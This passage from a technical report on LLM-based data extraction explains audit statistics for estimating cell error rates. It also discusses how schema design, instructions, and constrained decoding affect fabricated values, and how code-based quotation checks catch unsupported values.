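The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A clean sample of 100 cells therefore supports only the claim that fewer than about 3% of the cells are wrong. To claim an error rate below 0.5%, the company needs 3/0.005 = 600 clean cells. For this reason, a perfect audit is often weaker evidence than it sounds. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) found 100 of 100 sampled rows correct in a database of 5.5 million plant and animal traits, but gives a lower bound for accuracy of only 96.30%.

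A pipeline can fail this test even when it is good enough. If its true error rate is 0.3%, the chance of finding no errors in 600 cells is 0.997^600, or about 16%. The company should therefore plan for a few errors, which means checking more cells.

| Errors found | Upper bound on the error rate (95%) | Cells needed to claim under 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 600 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 950 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1,260 |
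| 5 | 10.5/n | 2,100 |

The audit also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose the true error rate is 0.5%, so that a sample of 600 has a 5% chance of containing no errors. If the auditors respond to every error by making a small change to the prompt that has no effect and drawing another 600, they have a 64% chance of getting an error-free sample within twenty attempts and reporting a success that was due to luck.

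The sample has to include empty cells, because some of them are omissions. Empty cells take longer to check than filled ones. An auditor can confirm a price by finding it in the contract, but has to read the whole document to confirm that there is no penalty clause.

Estimating a rate takes far more cells than showing that it is below a limit. For a margin of error d, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

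where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, the company needs 3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001², or about 19,100 cells. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. Most published validations are much smaller. If two of Zhao and colleagues' 500 answers in the best field were wrong, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

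Few companies need such a precise estimate. A buyer who only wants to know whether the table is good enough for a budget needs just an upper bound, but comparing two pipelines with error rates of 0.5% and 0.6% requires the larger sample.

### When errors come in clusters

These formulas assume that errors are independent. This is unlikely if auditors check whole contracts, because a lost page or bad scan can affect many cells at once. The 25 cells of one contract then provide less information about the error rate than 25 cells from different contracts.

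Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of cells checked per document. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how much errors tend to occur together in the same document. If r is 0, the errors are independent and the multiplier is 1. If r is 1, the cells of a contract are either all right or all wrong, so checking more than one of them adds nothing. For 25 cells and r = 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The company would need about 65,000 cells instead of 19,100, and as a rough guide, 2,040 clean cells instead of 600.

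Checking whole contracts can still take less time. The 65,000 cells are in 2,600 contracts, which take 130 hours to check at three minutes each. Checking one cell in each of 19,100 contracts would take 318 hours at one minute each. The company can estimate r from a small trial audit before it chooses a method.

Errors can also cluster across documents, as the DOGE script's did, which this formula does not account for. In a supply archive, one supplier's unusual template could cause the same misreading in every contract that uses it. Errors can also cluster in a single field. An overall error rate of 0.5% over 25 fields might mean that 24 of them have no errors and the first-year price is wrong in 12.5% of the contracts, which an audit that reports only the overall rate would not show.

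### Weighting a stratified sample

Auditors who know which cells are likely to be wrong can sample those cells more heavily. They divide the database into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. In the invented audit below, scanned contracts account for 4% of the archive's cells but half of the sample.

| Source of the cell | Cells in the archive | Cells checked | Errors found | Error rate |
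|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital PDFs | 2,400,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Scans | 100,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |

To get the overall rate, the auditors have to weight each stratum by its share of the archive:

0.96 × 0.3% + 0.04 × 8.0% ≈ 0.61%.

This implies about 15,200 wrong cells, more than half of them in the scans. If the auditors pool the sample without weights, they get 83 errors in 2,000 cells, or 4.15%, almost seven times the weighted rate. The pooled rate will instead be too low if an auditor skips contracts that are slow to open or hard to read and so checks too many easy ones.

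The overall estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample of 2,000 cells, with a margin of about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the company learns more about the scans. A simple random sample would have included only about 80 cells from them, with perhaps six errors, which is too few to conclude much. With 1,000 cells from the scans, the company can be confident that the scans are the main problem and might decide to have people retype those contracts.

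Published averages also depend on how different kinds of document are weighted. ExtractBench reports an overall pass rate of 4.6%, but the filings with 369 fields make up 84% of the fields it scored, and all of them failed. Giving the five kinds of document equal weight would raise the average to about 22%. Both averages are valid, but for a company that extracts data from loan agreements, the result for loan agreements is more useful than either.

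### Estimating the errors that nobody found

An audit gives the residual error rate, but it doesn't show how well a particular check works. One way to find out is to plant errors. Suppose the company changes 200 cells that it knows to be correct and runs its checks on the result. If the checks flag 170, they catch 85% of the planted errors. If the same checks have also found 340 genuine errors in the archive, not counting false rejections, then there are about 340/0.85 = 400 genuine errors in total, of which about 60 are undetected.

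With only 200 planted errors, the true share could easily be 80% or 90%, so the number left could be between about 38 and 85. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, which is a more serious problem. If the company replaces prices with random numbers, a check that searches the contract for each number will catch nearly all of them but miss real misreadings like Harrow's 510,000 euros. Parekh and colleagues' "dolphin choir" would be a poor test for the same reason, since few genuine errors are that absurd. The best errors to plant are probably copies of those that earlier audits found.

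Another method needs no planted errors, only two checkers who work separately on the same records. Suppose one finds 80 errors, the other finds 60, and 48 of them are the same. The first checker found 48 of the second checker's 60 errors, or 80%. If the first checker also found 80% of all the errors, the total is

80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

Together the two found 92 (80 + 60 − 48), so about eight remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

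The calculation assumes that the second checker is as likely to find an error the first checker found as one the first checker missed. This is often false, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose the records contain another 50 errors that neither checker can see, perhaps because both read the converted text and the converter had dropped a page. The checkers would still find 80 and 60 errors, with 48 in common, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total is 150 and 58 errors remain undetected. If the checkers look for different things, such as wrong numbers and wrong names, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

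Shared blind spots seem the more likely problem in extraction, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. The method is more trustworthy when different checkers also read different versions of the document, such as the original PDF and the converted text.

### When the reference answers are wrong

All these methods rely on somebody knowing the right answers. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested how far a hospital database could be relied on for those answers. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to extract 61 items per patient from German notes about men with prostate cancer. For the final test on ten patients, a medical physicist first reviewed the values staff had entered by hand and changed about 7.5% of them.

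The model's answers matched the corrected values in 83.8% of cells. Nachbar and colleagues divided the results into six categories, which show how much detail an overall match rate leaves out.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 79.0% |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 4.8% |
| A value | A different value | 8.6% |
| A value | "Unknown" | 2.0% |
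| "Unknown" | A value | 3.0% |
| Blank | A value | 2.5% |

Nachbar and colleagues attribute most of the errors in the last two rows to confusion between two ways of staging a cancer, one based on examination before treatment and the other on removed tissue. They call all the errors in these rows hallucinations, but those caused by this confusion are misreadings in the sense used here, not fabrications, because the model took a real value from the notes and put it in the wrong field.

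The unchecked data that the researchers used to develop the prompts shows how a faulty reference can make correct answers count as errors. The model scored poorly on the date of one early fitness assessment, so the researchers examined 24 patients for whom the model had returned a date but the database had none. The notes contained the assessment for 23 of them. The model had the right date for 14 and a wrong date or a placeholder for nine. A comparison with the database would have counted all 24 answers as errors, including the 14 correct dates that staff had missed.

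When the model is very accurate, most of its measured errors are really errors in the reference answers. Suppose a pipeline gets 0.5% of its cells wrong and an independent reference gets 7.5% wrong. The two will disagree on about 7.9% of the cells, so the pipeline's error rate will appear to be roughly sixteen times its true value. Benchmarks have fewer reference errors, but still too many to measure an error rate of half a per cent. The Structured Output Benchmark estimates from random samples that about 3% of its text records still contained errors after review. Barzelay and colleagues put the accuracy of their gold standard at about 98.5%. A program had filled in the boxes, so the values were known, but a language model had matched the boxes to the field names and sometimes got them wrong. They warn that differences of a percentage point or less between models scoring above 95% may reflect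 errors in the gold standard.

The usual remedy is to recheck the document wherever the pipeline and the reference disagree. This finds most of the errors in the reference but misses cells where both are wrong in the same way, for example because a clerk and the model both copied the price from an outdated version of the contract. Some cells also have no single right answer. The notes in Nachbar and colleagues' study sometimes gave a diagnosis date several times or only in part, so careful readers could disagree.

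Figures for human error vary as widely as those for models, and for similar reasons. Most of the evidence is old. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pooled 93 papers, the latest from 2008. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30% for a single person extracting data from medical studies, but that figure counts any small discrepancy from the reference as an error. Nachbar and colleagues' 7.5% is recent and comes from routine work, but covers only ten patients. At the low end, *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* found six errors in 1,100 values, or 0.5%, when staff copied test results from patient records and entered everything twice. Five of the six were typing errors.

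The 0.5% comes from an easy task, since the staff knew the tests well and mostly copied numbers. Even so, it is as high as the error rate that the company with 100,000 contracts hopes to measure. An auditor who is wrong about one cell in 200 would report about three errors in a perfect sample of 600. The company therefore needs a second person to check every error the auditor reports, and some planted errors to show how many the auditor misses.

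## Preventing errors through instructions, output forms and training

An audit can show that a table contains too many wrong cells, but somebody then has to find and fix them. People who favour prevention would rather improve the instructions, the schema or the model's training so that fewer wrong values arise.

### The case for prevention

Preventing an error removes the need to check for it, along with the risk of rejecting correct values during the check. Prevention can also put the right value in the cell, whereas a check that removes a misread price leaves the cell empty until somebody finds the correct one.

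Adding an instruction or changing the schema takes far less work than checking the results by hand. If a contract averages 10,000 tokens, a 30-token instruction makes the input 0.3% longer, and letting a field accept null takes one extra word in the schema. Checking the finished table against 100,000 contracts by hand would take thousands of hours.

Many fabrications also look avoidable. Some models reliably report that information is missing when the answer format allows it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because their developers' tests reward guessing. If so, developers could train them with scoring rules that reward abstention.

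Published advice for developers follows the same reasoning. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt based on common best practice, with lines such as "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about." *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) advises schema authors to "Leave minItems off lists whose length the document decides" (minItems sets a list's minimum length).

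Advice on structured outputs is more cautious, because a valid record can still contain wrong values. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tells developers to treat validity "as an interface SLO, not as a task-success metric". An SLO (service-level objective) is a reliability target for software.

### One question in three answer formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how the answer format affects fabrication when the information is missing. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to forty invented social-media posts. Each post showed counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies themselves, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

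Each model answered the same question about the same posts in three formats:

- **Free text:** two to four sentences.
- **JSON with an escape value:** the model could enter "insufficient_evidence" in fields with a closed list of options, and null in text and list fields.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and quote a representative reaction. No field allowed it to abstain.

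The table shows the share of answers that contained a fabrication. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, except that Claude Opus had 53 in each JSON format.

| Model | Free text | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
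| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Five other open models | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5. In free text, it fabricated in one of 40 trials and reported in the other 39 that it had no replies to analyze. With required fields, it fabricated every time, for example by calling opinion "mixed" and listing three themes from replies that did not exist. Only the format had changed, so it must have caused the difference.

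Usman concludes more broadly that the form itself causes hallucination, but the evidence for this is weaker in the other models. Most of the open models already fabricated in more than 80% of their free-text answers, so the form could not raise the rate much. Usman also writes that all nine open models ignored the escape value, but Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 60% of trials with it and 100% without it.

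The study has other limits. It is a single-author preprint. Usman built its synthetic inputs to be unanswerable, so the 100% figures do not estimate how often a pipeline would fabricate values from real contracts. Models may also guess more when asked about the mood of a crowd than when asked about governing law. A model judge scored the free-text answers, although code scored the JSON.

A second test used twenty customer-support tickets. In the control, where the tickets contained a transcript of the customer's call, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models each filled every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so requiring the fields caused no visible errors when the information was available.

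### Why a closed list forces an invention

When the transcript was missing and the fields were required, GPT-5.5 again fabricated a customer sentiment in all 20 trials. It typically chose "frustrated", which it inferred from the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in three trials. It never invented a quotation and wrote "no quote available" in the text field instead, although Usman's abstract suggests that it did invent quotations.

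A text field can hold a disclaimer like this, but a closed list accepts only the options in it. Suppose the Harrow contract names no governing law, and the model assigns 90% probability to "not stated", 6% to Sweden, 3% to England and 1% to Germany. If the list contains only the three countries, constrained decoding blocks "not stated" and rescales the rest to 60%, 30% and 10%. Any answer is then a fabrication, and the database stores "Sweden" with no record that the model had assigned 90% to "not stated".

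Sometimes the prompt specifies which value to invent. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs the model to enter "#" in a required text field that it cannot fill. For a closed list, the model must choose the first option unless the schema specifies another default. A company could easily search its database for "#" later. But if "England" came first in the list of governing laws, every contract without a governing-law clause would appear to be under English law.

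The following schema for three fields of a supply contract has this problem. Guarantors are companies that promise to pay if the buyer does not.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["governing_law", "late_penalty_pct", "guarantors"],
  "properties": {
    "governing_law": {"enum": ["England", "Germany", "Sweden"]},
    "late_penalty_pct": {"type": "number"},
    "guarantors": {
      "type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1
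    }
  }
}
```

A contract with no governing-law clause, penalty or guarantor forces three fabrications. The repaired version has a correct answer for each field:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["governing_law", "late_penalty_pct", "guarantors"],
  "properties": {
    "governing_law": {
      "enum": ["England", "Germany", "Sweden", "other", "not_stated"]
    },
    "late_penalty_pct": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
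    "guarantors": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
  }
}
```

The option "other" covers contracts under Danish law, for example, which the model would otherwise have to misclassify. An empty list is now the correct answer for a contract without guarantors. All three fields are still required, so the model has to return each one even if it is null. This preserves Ferguson and colleagues' distinction between a field the model marked as empty and one it left out.

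The schema should also offer a way to abstain because a model that refuses the format breaks the pipeline. Claude Haiku's rate in the table is 0% because it answered in prose in all 40 trials, explaining why it couldn't fill the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. These answers contained no fabrications, but a parser treats them as malformed output. If a fifth of the company's contracts had no governing-law clause, a model that behaved like Haiku would cause 20,000 visible failures, which are better than silent errors but still require someone to deal with them.

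On the support tickets, Opus refused in a more useful way, by returning valid JSON in its own structure, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A developer could include such a status field in the schema so that ordinary code can send documents with that status to a person.

### Whether models use the escape value

An escape value helps only if the model uses it. Usman tested this further by giving the unanswerable posts to five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Constrained decoding prevented the models from refusing in prose, but the schema allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null in every field.

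All five fabricated in every trial. They never used the escape on the three fields that mattered, which were the sentiment, the themes and the representative reaction. They used it 12 times on a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical record, the model called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written, and then marked the level of controversy as "insufficient_evidence". (Usman's text counts 203 trials, while the results table shows 200.)

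Usman takes this as evidence that the models noticed the escape option but would not choose it over giving an answer. The counts cannot establish that, because all 12 uses came from two models and the other three never used it anywhere. The test does show that models can fail to use a permitted value even when it is the only correct one.

Barali and Paudel got more encouraging results from real documents. They gave eight open models 558 texts, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports, and asked for lists of items such as requests or medications. They knew how many items each text contained and varied the minimum number of entries the schema required. When an email contained one request but the schema required at least three, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

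The table shows the share of lists with more entries than the text had true items.

| Minimum in the schema | Texts with no items, minimum of 1 | Texts with fewer items than a minimum of 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| Stated in the prompt only | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Enforced by constrained decoding | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| Enforced, but "N/A" allowed | 30.0% | 51.0% |

For texts with no items, allowing "N/A" removed the whole effect of requiring a minimum number of items. This conflicts with Usman's finding that small open models do not use an escape value. The difference may be due to a sentence Barali and Paudel added to the prompt explaining when to use "N/A". Model size may matter too, because their two smallest models rarely used the option and still padded 83% and 90% of lists when the minimum was three or five. It may also be easier for models to detect that an email contains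 no request than that a post gives no evidence of a mood. No study has tested these explanations separately.

Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% of 9,542 real-world schemas required at least one item in a list of text entries or objects. Removing this minimum is a simpler fix than adding "N/A", and it reduced the share of lists with false entries from 82% or more to about a third. The remaining false entries were ordinary extraction errors, which the schema did not force.

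Retries can undo the benefit of a correct abstention. When a model returned fewer entries than the stated minimum, Barali and Paudel sent the answer back once with the validation error, as many software libraries do. Among these retried answers, the share of padded lists rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3, a larger open model. The first answer was often correct but failed validation, and the retry replaced this visible failure with a silent error.

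### What instructions change

Usman also tested instructing models not to infer sentiment and to state when they had no data on reactions. In free text, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated in every trial. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, which a strict validator would reject. Opus mostly avoided fabrication with or without the instruction.

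This part of the study had only ten trials per model. A model that fabricates in all ten could still have a true fabrication rate as low as about 74%, so the study might have missed a modest benefit. The free-text figures came from an earlier version of the task and are not directly comparable with the others. Still, the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem for GPT-5.5, and telling a model to abstain is of little use when the schema gives it no way to record an abstention.

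General appeals to accuracy seem to do less than specific instructions. Simhi and colleagues took trivia questions that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had answered correctly six times out of six. They asked the questions again with instructions such as "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate." This time the models got about 4% to 12% wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but now answered "Arctic fox".

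The instruction did not necessarily cause these errors, because the prompts also differed in their examples. The first round showed the models three sample questions with answers, and the second showed only one. Another prompt in the same study allows a more informative comparison. It was full of typing errors and told the model to answer as a weak student who only needed to pass, yet error rates were only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points higher than under the appeals to truthfulness. The questions tested the models' memory, so the effect on extraction could be larger or smaller.

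Telling a model to ignore specific items can have side effects. In *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis*, Nair and Shraga (2026) extracted amounts from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. When Llama-3 8B returned wrong amounts, they added rules telling it to ignore items such as research tax credits or unused borrowing capacity.

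The evaluation used F1, which combines precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) and recall (the share of available answers that the model finds). An answer counted as correct only if the amount, the year and a marker for company-wide figures were all right. With the extra rules, F1 fell from 40.3% to 31.1% for short-term debt, from 34.5% to 27.9% for research spending, and from 34.6% to 19.0% for credit facilities. Precision stayed high while recall dropped steeply, so the model was leaving out correct values along with wrong ones.

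Nair and Shraga call this "constraint paralysis" and say that too many rules fracture the model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another. They did not measure attention, so this explanation is a guess, and the model may instead have applied the rules too broadly. They also report that the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed complex prohibitions, but their description of the method suggests they tested it with prompts from before the decline. Each test used at most 100 passages. Llama-3 8B dates from 2024, so newer models may follow long lists of rules better.

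Barali and Paudel found the same trade-off when they added an instruction to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum. With this instruction, models padded a slightly smaller share of lists than they did with no minimum, but they missed 24.3% of true items, up from 17.0% when there was no minimum.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the value is absent. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 contracts have no late-delivery penalty, and a stricter instruction cuts fabrications in those cells from 5% to 1%. This prevents 800 errors. If the instruction also raises omissions from 1% to 2% in the other 80,000 contracts, it causes 800 new errors, and the total doesn't change. For a field that nearly every contract states, such as the supplier, the same instruction would cause more errors than it prevents. The company could still prefer the stricter instruction for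 penalties, because billing a supplier for an invented penalty may cost more than overlooking a real one.

### More steps and more training

If one instruction is not enough, a developer might divide the work into several steps. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 90 papers about intercropping (growing two or more crops together). The models had to fill 42 fields for each comparison of crops. The study compared three methods: a single direct prompt, a two-step workflow that first marked the relevant passages and then built the records, and a system of several agents (model instances with separate tasks and tools).

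The direct prompt scored highest for all six open models. Its best average was 0.577, on a score from 0 to 1 that combines correct values, unsupported values and omissions. Some of its lead arose because the other methods more often returned no records for a paper. When Lu and colleagues counted only papers for which all three methods returned records, the direct prompt still scored highest for four of the six models.

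They also read the outputs for eight papers to see what had gone wrong. The two-step workflow sometimes lost context when it reduced a paper to marked passages. The agents carried early mistakes into later steps, and in one case returned fifteen records for a paper that contained two. These results suggest that extra steps can introduce errors, though they do not rule out a better workflow.

Training on the extraction task itself can do much more. *STAGE* (2026) trained models to turn text into JSON and raised a small model's value accuracy from about 69% to 91%. Such training requires suitable examples and control over the model, so it takes more work than adding an instruction. The gain in value accuracy is not direct evidence that the model learned to abstain.

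The evidence for training models to abstain is weaker. Usman concludes from differences among the three Claude models that training matters more than size. Haiku, the smallest, refused to fill the required fields about social-media reactions, Sonnet filled them in 90% of trials, and Opus mostly refused. The conclusion is plausible, but Usman tested only finished models and did not vary their training. Sonnet also refused in all 20 trials to complete the tickets with missing transcripts, even though it had invented reactions to posts, so good behavior on one kind of document may not carry over to another.

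Some training may make models less likely to abstain. Barali and Paudel cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, in which training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average. In their own tests, letting Qwen3.5-9B write out its reasoning first raised the share of padded lists from about 45% to more than 80%. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the text had too few items, but padded the list anyway.

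### The dispute over constrained decoding

Constrained decoding fixes many format errors. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), it raised the rate at which very small models produced JSON that fitted a schema by up to 27 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes answers less accurate.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that it does not. At each step t, the decoder blocks the forbidden tokens and divides the probabilities of the others by their total, Z_t. If the correct answer Y* has T tokens, its new probability is

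P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*),

because no Z_t can be greater than 1. For example, suppose the correct answer is a single token with probability 0.6, and tokens that break the schema have a combined probability of 0.2. Blocking them raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. If a contract names no governing law, the list of three countries contains no correct answer, so the model cannot give one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The proof also compares answers that follow the same prompt and reasoning, but a strict format may prevent the model from reasoning before it answers.

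In experiments with eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format. Rules about the content gave the most consistent gains. For instance, a rule could require exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four words. A contract schema could use a similar rule to require a plausible notice period.

Ray found that enforcing a schema during decoding caused large losses of accuracy in models with up to 3 billion parameters. In one test, a model had to turn a meeting request into a calendar entry, a task close to extraction because the request contained all the details. Every answer was valid whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcement reduced the share of correct answers from 91.5% to 48%. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes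 for a 30-minute meeting.

This result seems to contradict the proof, because the schema allowed the correct duration. The decoder may have forced the model to write the JSON in an unfamiliar way, but Ray did not establish the cause. The result comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 examples. Another small model in the study, SmolLM2, became more accurate with an enforced schema, and its score depended on the software that ran it.

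Two other studies tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it, and reached opposite conclusions. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on maths, science and logic questions. Requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking three open models for JSON barely lowered accuracy, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.3 points on 200 school maths problems. The models, questions and software differed, so neither result is likely to hold everywhere.

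Lee and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy from JSON output in three newer commercial models. For the open models, they recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format. A schema can do something similar in one request if it places a text field for the reasoning before the field for the value. The reasoning must come first because a model writes from left to right. For the Harrow contract, the model could first write that 480,000 euros applies to year one and 510,000 from year two, and then fill in the price.

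None of these studies tested that arrangement on contracts, and most of their tasks required more calculation than extraction does. The best evidence for extraction comes from *STAGE*. Without extra training, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 92.1% to 95.2% but lowered value accuracy from 69.1% to 66.9%. *LLMStructBench* also found slightly fewer completely correct answers with enforcement. A two-point loss would be four times the 0.5% error rate the company hopes for, so the company should compare both settings on its own contracts before choosing one.

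### Absent values and present values

The case for prevention is strongest when the document does not state the value. If a required field has a closed list with no "not stated" option, the model has to make up a value, and adding the option has almost no downside. The company should add it to every field that a contract might omit, explain it in the prompt, and avoid retrying extractions that correctly return it. It should then test its chosen model on contracts known to lack the relevant clause, because some models rarely use the option.

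Models may still fabricate data when given an escape value such as "N/A". GPT-5.5 fabricated in none of 40 trials with an escape value, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 7%. In Barali and Paudel's tests, models with the "N/A" option listed items for 30% of the texts that contained none.

The case for prevention is much weaker when the document does state the value. The Harrow contract gives two prices, so an instruction to return null when no price appears does not help the model choose the right one. Training on similar contracts or letting the model reason before answering might help, although such reasoning made one model more likely to pad its lists. Stricter instructions can make a model omit values it would otherwise have extracted correctly. Prevention alone did not bring the error rate near 0.5% on real documents in any of these studies.

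## Checking each value against its source with code

People who hold the second view use deterministic checks to find the wrong values that remain in the table after prevention. These checks are ordinary code that runs without a language model. The simplest search the source document for the value or for the passage that is supposed to support it.

### The case for code

The main argument for checking with code is that code does not share a model's tendency to favour what is typical. A model might invent a late-delivery penalty of one per cent a week because many supply contracts have one, and a second model might accept the figure for the same reason. A text search only compares characters, so an invented clause fails the check however ordinary it sounds.

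Code also runs quickly. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* describes a database that Jeff Wang extracted from an encyclopedia of tropical species. Wang's software searched the source texts for 5.4 million quotations in about eleven minutes. The same search would take longer for 2.5 million contract cells, because contracts are much longer than encyclopedia entries, but it would need hardly any human time.

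Finally, people can audit the verdicts. Code gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same input, but language models often don't. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues extracted legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) and got different outputs for identical inputs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero and a fixed random seed. If the pipeline also stores a passage with each value, a reviewer can often check the value by reading one sentence instead of a whole contract.

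### The quotation check, step by step

A quotation check tests whether the passage that the model cites as evidence occurs in the source. A fuller version also tests whether the value follows from the passage:

1. **Request a passage with each value.** The schema has a second field for each value, which the model fills with the exact words that support it.
2. **Normalise both texts.** Code converts the passage and the document to lower case, replaces line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and makes all quotation marks the same style.
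3. **Locate the passage.** Code searches the normalised document for the normalised passage.
4. **Test the value.** For a numerical field, code reads every number in the passage and looks for one that equals the value.
5. **Accept, null or flag.** Code accepts a value that passes both tests. If the passage is absent, it sets the cell to null and keeps the original answer in a log. If the passage is genuine but does not contain the value, it flags the cell for a person.

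In Python, the core of the check for a numerical field takes a few lines:

```python
def check(value, passage, document):
    if value is None:
        return "abstained"
    if not passage or len(passage) < 10:
        return "flag"
    if normalise(passage) not in normalise(document):
        return "null"
    if value not in numbers_in(passage):
        return "flag"
    return "accept"
```

The minimum length matters because Python treats an empty string as part of every text, so an empty passage would always match. A passage consisting only of "90" would be nearly as useless in a contract with a page 90, because it could match the page number.

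Suppose the model processes the Harrow contract again and this time cites a passage for each value.

| Cell returned | Passage the model cites | Text in the converted contract | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period: 90 | "on ninety days' written notice" | The same words, split over two lines | Accept |
| Late-delivery penalty: 1.0 | "a penalty of 1% for each week of delay" | No such words | Null |
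| First-year price: 480000 | "EUR 480,000 in the first contract year" | "EUR 480,000 in the Page 7 of 31 first contract year" | Null |

The notice period passes the check because normalisation removes the line break and the number reader converts "ninety" to 90. The invented penalty clause fails, so its cell correctly becomes null.

The third verdict is a false rejection. The price is right, but the PDF converter left a page footer in the middle of the sentence, and the model omitted the footer from its quotation. The quotation therefore doesn't match the source text, and the correct price is left out of the extracted data.

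Developers can reduce false rejections by removing footers first or by accepting near matches, but loose matching can miss wrong numbers. "EUR 430,000 in the first contract year" differs from the genuine passage in only one of 38 characters, so a rule that requires only 95% similarity would accept it. Heavy normalisation can also hide errors. If code removes all punctuation, 4,800.00 and 480,000 both become 480000. It is safer to allow small differences in the words but none in the numbers.

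*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a study of prostate scans at University College London Hospitals that will use a quotation check. A language model will extract facts such as illnesses and smoking habits from clinic letters and quote the words that support each one. In an example based on an invented letter, the model reports that the patient has diabetes and quotes "type 2 diabetes". Code finds those words in the letter and keeps the value. The model also reports COPD, a chronic lung disease, and quotes "long-standing COPD". That phrase isn't in the letter, so the code sets the value to null and flags the case. There are no results yet on how many errors the check catches.

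### Five and a half million traits

Wang's database shows how a quotation check works on a very large scale. For each species, a model from Xiaomi received a short text and a list of 25 traits, such as size, growth rate and toxicity. For each trait, it had to return either a value with a quotation or null. Code then rejected any value whose quotation was not in the text or that broke the schema's rules. For instance, a growth rate had to be one of five terms, and a plant's minimum temperature had to lie between −10 and 30 °C.

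| Outcome | Candidate cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,745,167 | 52.99% |
| Model abstained | 4,062,439 | 37.47% |
| Rejected: quotation not found | 1,025,226 | 9.46% |
| Rejected: trait or value not allowed | 9,546 | 0.09% |

The total was 10.8 million candidate cells. Some species went through the model more than once, and removing the repeats left 5,489,881 stored rows.

The quotation check rejected about 15% of the values the model proposed. The 9.46% figure is lower because its total includes cells where the model proposed no value. Some of the rejected values were probably right but had a slightly altered quotation. Wang's hand checks covered only stored rows, so they can't be used to estimate the false rejection rate. If one rejection in ten was a mistake, the check removed about 100,000 correct values.

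The 0.09% says little about accuracy, since a model can easily pick the wrong growth rate from a list of five.

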